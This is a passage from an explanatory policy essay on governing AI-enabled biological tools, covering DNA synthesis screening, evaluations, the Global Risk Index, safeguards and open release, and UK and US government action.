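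RAND researchers tested LLM agents on this kind of work in June 2026. The agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum, which represents leading AI developers and helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, concludes that testing LLMs and biological tools separately may miss dangers that arise when they are used together. It expects agents to lower barriers for novices and let experts combine tools in more ambitious ways. In some cases, agents might also help people rebuild tools to which developers had restricted access.

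Moulange also expects AI agents to change how people work with biological data. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he predicts that people will soon send their biology questions to agents. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, treats AI models, biological data and manufacturing as layers of one system that can turn a digital design into a physical product. In its view, the most immediate danger is that AI makes it easier for people to misuse existing knowledge.

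The distinction between LLMs and BTs still explains where an ability comes from. In a combined system, the BT may supply an accurate prediction while the LLM controls when to run the BT and how to use its output. But the distinction no longer reliably shows who can use that ability, since a novice may be able to run a tool without being able to judge its output or do the laboratory work that follows.

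Nelson and Rose's risk chain is more useful after this change than their sorting of individual tools, because analysts can assess what an AI agent and its tools achieve together at each step without separating their contributions. Analysts still have little evidence about the laboratory steps. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to LLMs with additional tools, and the RAND researchers tested how AI agents used software, not whether they helped anyone produce a biological agent.

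## What governments should do about biological AI tools

Rose was already advising the UK government on biosecurity when she began to publish on AI. In June 2023, four months before her first report on AI and biological weapons, she was lead author of a response to the government's new Biological Security Strategy, a plan to make the UK resilient to natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats by 2030. The response mentioned AI only once, but it recommended "proportionate, evidence-based" measures on new technology, an approach Rose later took to BTs.

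### The Biological Security Strategy

Rose and colleagues welcomed the government's plans to appoint a lead minister, monitor pathogens across the country and set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council, through which outside experts would advise officials. They also praised the Biothreats Radar, a planned system for tracking threats as they appear. Several of these commitments matched recommendations their organisations had made earlier, but the government had held an open consultation, so those recommendations may not have prompted them.

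Most of the criticisms from Rose and her colleagues were about delivery. The government had announced £1.5 billion a year without making clear whether any of it was new money. It had set 15 goals but few measurable targets, and they asked for measurable targets by September 2023. It wanted the UK to lead the world in "responsible innovation" but gave little detail about which rules it would adopt at home. They also wanted better evidence on how to control an outbreak without drugs or vaccines, since those would probably arrive late.

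Rose was still asking for milestones on 30 April 2024, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into engineering biology. She suggested that by mid to late 2024 the government should name the areas of responsible innovation in which it intended to lead (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025), by July 2025 the government had a lead minister and a dedicated unit in the Cabinet Office, and had released a first version of the Radar within government that May. It had also created a framework for measuring progress in numbers, which partly answers the request for targets. But the framework is internal, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the government is on schedule.

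The government renamed the leadership council the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. Rose was a member in April 2024. The panel later recommended that the government publish guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the government did so. This is the clearest link between a body Rose sat on and a government decision. But the panel also includes people from industry, universities and other think tanks, and the government does not say what any one member contributed.

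### Screening DNA orders and tracing engineered organisms

Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to make the DNA, and many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Rose told the Lords committee that screening was voluntary and that companies had no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer.

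She thought screening should be mandatory, for two reasons that CLTR had heard from the companies themselves. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. A legal duty would also help companies explain to customers why they were asking personal questions. She recommended introducing the requirement in steps, starting with public guidance on good practice. The UK's voluntary guidance fits that first step, and the government has kept the option of making it law.

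The day before Rose's hearing, the White House released a US screening framework. Companies would first compare orders with official lists of controlled organisms and toxins. By October 2026, they would also look for sequences known to make an organism more harmful or transmissible, even if the organism was not on a list. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

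AI makes the second kind of check more important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers used protein-design tools to produce variants of dangerous proteins. Existing screening software, which looks for similarity to known sequences, did not reliably detect the variants because they were too different. The researchers reported the problem and updated software performed much better, but according to the review, further advances in design will probably require stronger screening.

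Screening has other gaps that better software at one company cannot close. A buyer can split an order between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole sequence, or print the DNA in a laboratory with a benchtop machine. In 2023, Rose and colleagues asked the government to consider rules for makers of these machines as well as for DNA suppliers. Piers Millett, who gave evidence alongside Rose, added that a buyer could order from a country with weaker controls. He wanted an international standard, while Rose argued that other countries often follow the UK and US once those two set good rules.

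Much less is publicly known about Rose's work on tracing engineered organisms. She mentioned it to the committee only in passing, as one subject of a new US–UK dialogue on biological security. Millett credited her and CLTR with related work on metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular pathogen. He argued that investigators need to know which microbes normally circulate before they can recognise an unusual one, and then judge whether someone made it deliberately.

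The UK has since launched a Microbial Forensics Consortium to help laboratories tell natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks. It covers ten laboratories and began with just over £1 million. One of its early exercises tests whether the laboratories can spot signs of genetic engineering. The government does not link the consortium to Rose or CLTR.

### Advice to the United States

Moulange and Rose made their first joint proposal on BTs in *Bio x AI*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of six policy ideas chosen by competition. They wrote it soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for evaluations of whether AI models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Moulange and Rose pointed out that these models included BTs as well as LLMs.

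They expected the order's 270-day deadline to be very hard to meet. Universities and companies had made little progress on tests for BTs, and governments had mostly tested LLMs. Dual use made the tests harder to design. A tool that predicts which viral mutations would help scientists improve a vaccine can probably also identify mutations that would help a virus escape one, so a good score could be evidence of both benefit and danger.

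Moulange and Rose therefore asked the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to set up a joint programme to develop capability evaluations. The programme would cost $2 million to start and $2 million a year until 2030. A further $10 million a year would pay for a secure facility at the Department of Energy where researchers could try the evaluations on many kinds of BT. The US standards agency would write standards for the evaluations, and intelligence agencies would use the results to judge what weapons other countries could develop.

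They compared this with testing a drug before it goes on sale. They also argued that evaluations would let the government regulate the few most dangerous tools and avoid blanket rules that would slow useful research. Running the programme inside government, with help from companies and universities, would keep sensitive test results more secure than leaving the work to outside evaluators.

### Advice to the United Kingdom

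In 2024 Smith and colleagues, including both Moulange and Rose, wrote that evaluations were not "currently a practical method" for assessing the risk from BTs. They made three other recommendations to the UK government:

- The government should regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts to find out which BTs pose risks.
- The AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the country's main research funder should pay for research into technical safeguards. A BT might, for example, refuse to produce harmful sequences or reserve some abilities for approved users.
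- The technology department should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to follow them voluntarily, while it looked for other ways to encourage compliance.

Smith and colleagues thought nobody yet understood the risks or the safeguards well enough to decide what a law should cover. Their plan would produce that knowledge and give the government something to use in the meantime. Rose had told the Lords committee much the same about AI in general. She said it was too early to regulate, but that the risks might eventually justify it. She wanted officials to test repeatedly what models could do.

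### Whether Rose changed her mind

The two papers seem to conflict. Moulange and Rose told the US that without evaluations it could not decide which tools to regulate. Soon afterwards they told the UK that a review of published research could help decide which standards should apply to which models.

The different circumstances of the US and UK explain much of the difference. The US proposal requested money to develop good evaluations because a presidential order required them and the US had national laboratories with long experience of assessing weapons technology. It did not claim that good evaluations already existed. The UK had no such order. A literature review needs less equipment and can cover hundreds of tools, whereas each evaluation has to suit a particular kind of tool.

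But that may not be the whole explanation. If the authors still thought that developing evaluations was most urgent, they could have asked the UK to fund research on them, but their research recommendation was about safeguards. They had probably become less hopeful that evaluations would be ready soon. The UK paper also had two more authors, Smith and Nelson, who may have influenced its emphasis. Both papers still recommend that governments find out what the tools can do before regulating them.

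*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists several evaluations that did not exist when Moulange and Rose wrote, but warns that a model can pass some of them by using simple statistical features of a sequence, such as its length. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that only 2.3% reported any risk-related evaluation, and most of those were leading LLMs.

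### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe published a review much like the one Smith and colleagues had recommended, though they carried it out themselves instead of leaving it to government. Neither RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* nor Zakaria's (2026) presentation in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* credits Rose with a role in the review.

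The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and predicting pathogens' properties. They found 890 tools in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, making 1,131 in all. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107.) They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, then chose 57 to represent a range of tasks and designs. They assessed how useful each of the 57 tools' abilities would be for misuse, how mature the tool was and how easily people could get it, then combined the results into one score.

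| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Several Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The researchers found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how accessible it was, which suggests that developers were not systematically restricting access to the more dangerous ones.

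The 23% figure applies only to the 57 advanced tools and is weak evidence about the other thousand. The ratings also depend largely on published descriptions, and a tool may work better or worse than its developers report. The Index was meant to identify tools for closer study, and for the highest-priority ones Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a tool. This fits both of Rose's proposals, since a literature review can cover the whole field cheaply and governments can then pay for evaluations of the few tools that need them.

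Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, so a single review soon goes out of date. RAND is building an observatory that will look for new tools continuously, with a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk from their own models.

### Safeguards and open release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. The figure probably comes from an Epoch AI dataset. Villalobos and Atanasov described more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, and fewer than 3% of them had safeguards.

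Epoch AI's newer survey found documented safeguards for a similar share of models overall, 3.2%, but the share was 95% among leading LLMs and only 1.4% among the other models. The lower figure does not measure danger, because many BTs would be of little use to an attacker and may not need safeguards. Epoch AI also used AI to extract most of its data and manually checked only the safeguards it found, so it may have missed others. The Index's Red tools are a better guide to where safeguards are needed.

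Open release makes safeguards much harder to maintain. If a developer runs a BT on its own servers, it can check users, block some requests and withdraw the tool. Once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer can do none of this. Users can also retrain the model. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the DNA model's training data, but other researchers added data on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

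This is a serious problem for the advice to study BTs before regulating them, because a government that later decides a tool is too dangerous may be unable to withdraw it. The voluntary guidelines were meant to reduce this risk by persuading developers to add protections before release. Refusals, one of the safeguards Smith and colleagues suggested researching, may also be harder to build into BTs than into chatbots. When a model receives only a protein sequence, there is no request in ordinary language to indicate the user's purpose, so much of the checking has to happen outside the model.

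### Voluntary rules and the burden on research

Voluntary guidelines are most likely to work when a few large developers agree to follow them. A handful of companies build the leading LLMs, but universities produce most published BTs, and the Index found tools from 76 countries. Rose's argument for mandatory DNA screening also applies to BTs, because under voluntary guidelines careful developers would bear costs that others could avoid. Her different advice on BTs is still reasonable, since a DNA supplier has a specific order and customer to check, while nobody had agreed what a BT developer should check for.

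Oliver Crook, another contributor to the US collection, suggested a way to give such rules more force without a new law. Researchers would complete a checklist of risks and benefits at each stage of building a BT, a committee at their institution would review it, and funders would receive the result. Researchers who depend on grants would have a strong reason to cooperate, but private companies that need no public money would not be covered.

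Stricter controls could protect the public better but would burden science more. NTI proposes managed access, under which developers would match access to a tool's risk and verify that users are legitimate. That could keep the most dangerous tools from anonymous users, but researchers at small or little-known institutions might find it harder to prove who they are.

In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman considered limits on access and, citing Smith, Rose and their colleagues, concluded that governments might do better to start with literature reviews and voluntary guidelines. The citation shows that the work influenced other policy researchers, but not that it influenced the government. Ritchie and colleagues also drew on Nelson and Rose's 2023 report for the idea that tighter controls on DNA orders could reduce the danger even if powerful biological AI tools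 remained widely available.

### What governments did next

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including the instruction on which Moulange and Rose had based their proposal. The instruction's 270-day deadline had passed the previous July, but it is unclear whether any agency had taken up their programme. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended testing leading AI systems for national security risks and requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. It did not propose rules for developers of biological AI tools.

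The UK has gone further in testing AI than in overseeing biological AI tools. By July 2025 it had a permanent team to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. The government's progress report lists neither a regular review of biological AI tools nor guidelines for their developers, though the government says some of its work is secret. Its plans for the following year included "proportionate policy solutions" for the risks of combining engineering biology with AI and other new technologies.

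The government elected in 2024 had also promised a law on the most powerful AI systems but had not passed one by mid-2025, according to Ritchie and colleagues. They suggest applying it to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or within a factor of ten of the largest model. The highest figure Epoch AI reports for a biological model is about 10^24, a hundredth of the first threshold. A dangerous BT could therefore fall outside a law written for LLMs, which supports Smith and colleagues' view that BTs need separate measures.

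Some researchers now want governments to control access to BTs as well as assess them. In August 2026, RAND published a plan with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The plan recommends protecting some of the biological tools and datasets that scientists use for medical research, restricting access to the materials needed to make a weapon, and treating public health preparedness as a way to deter attacks.
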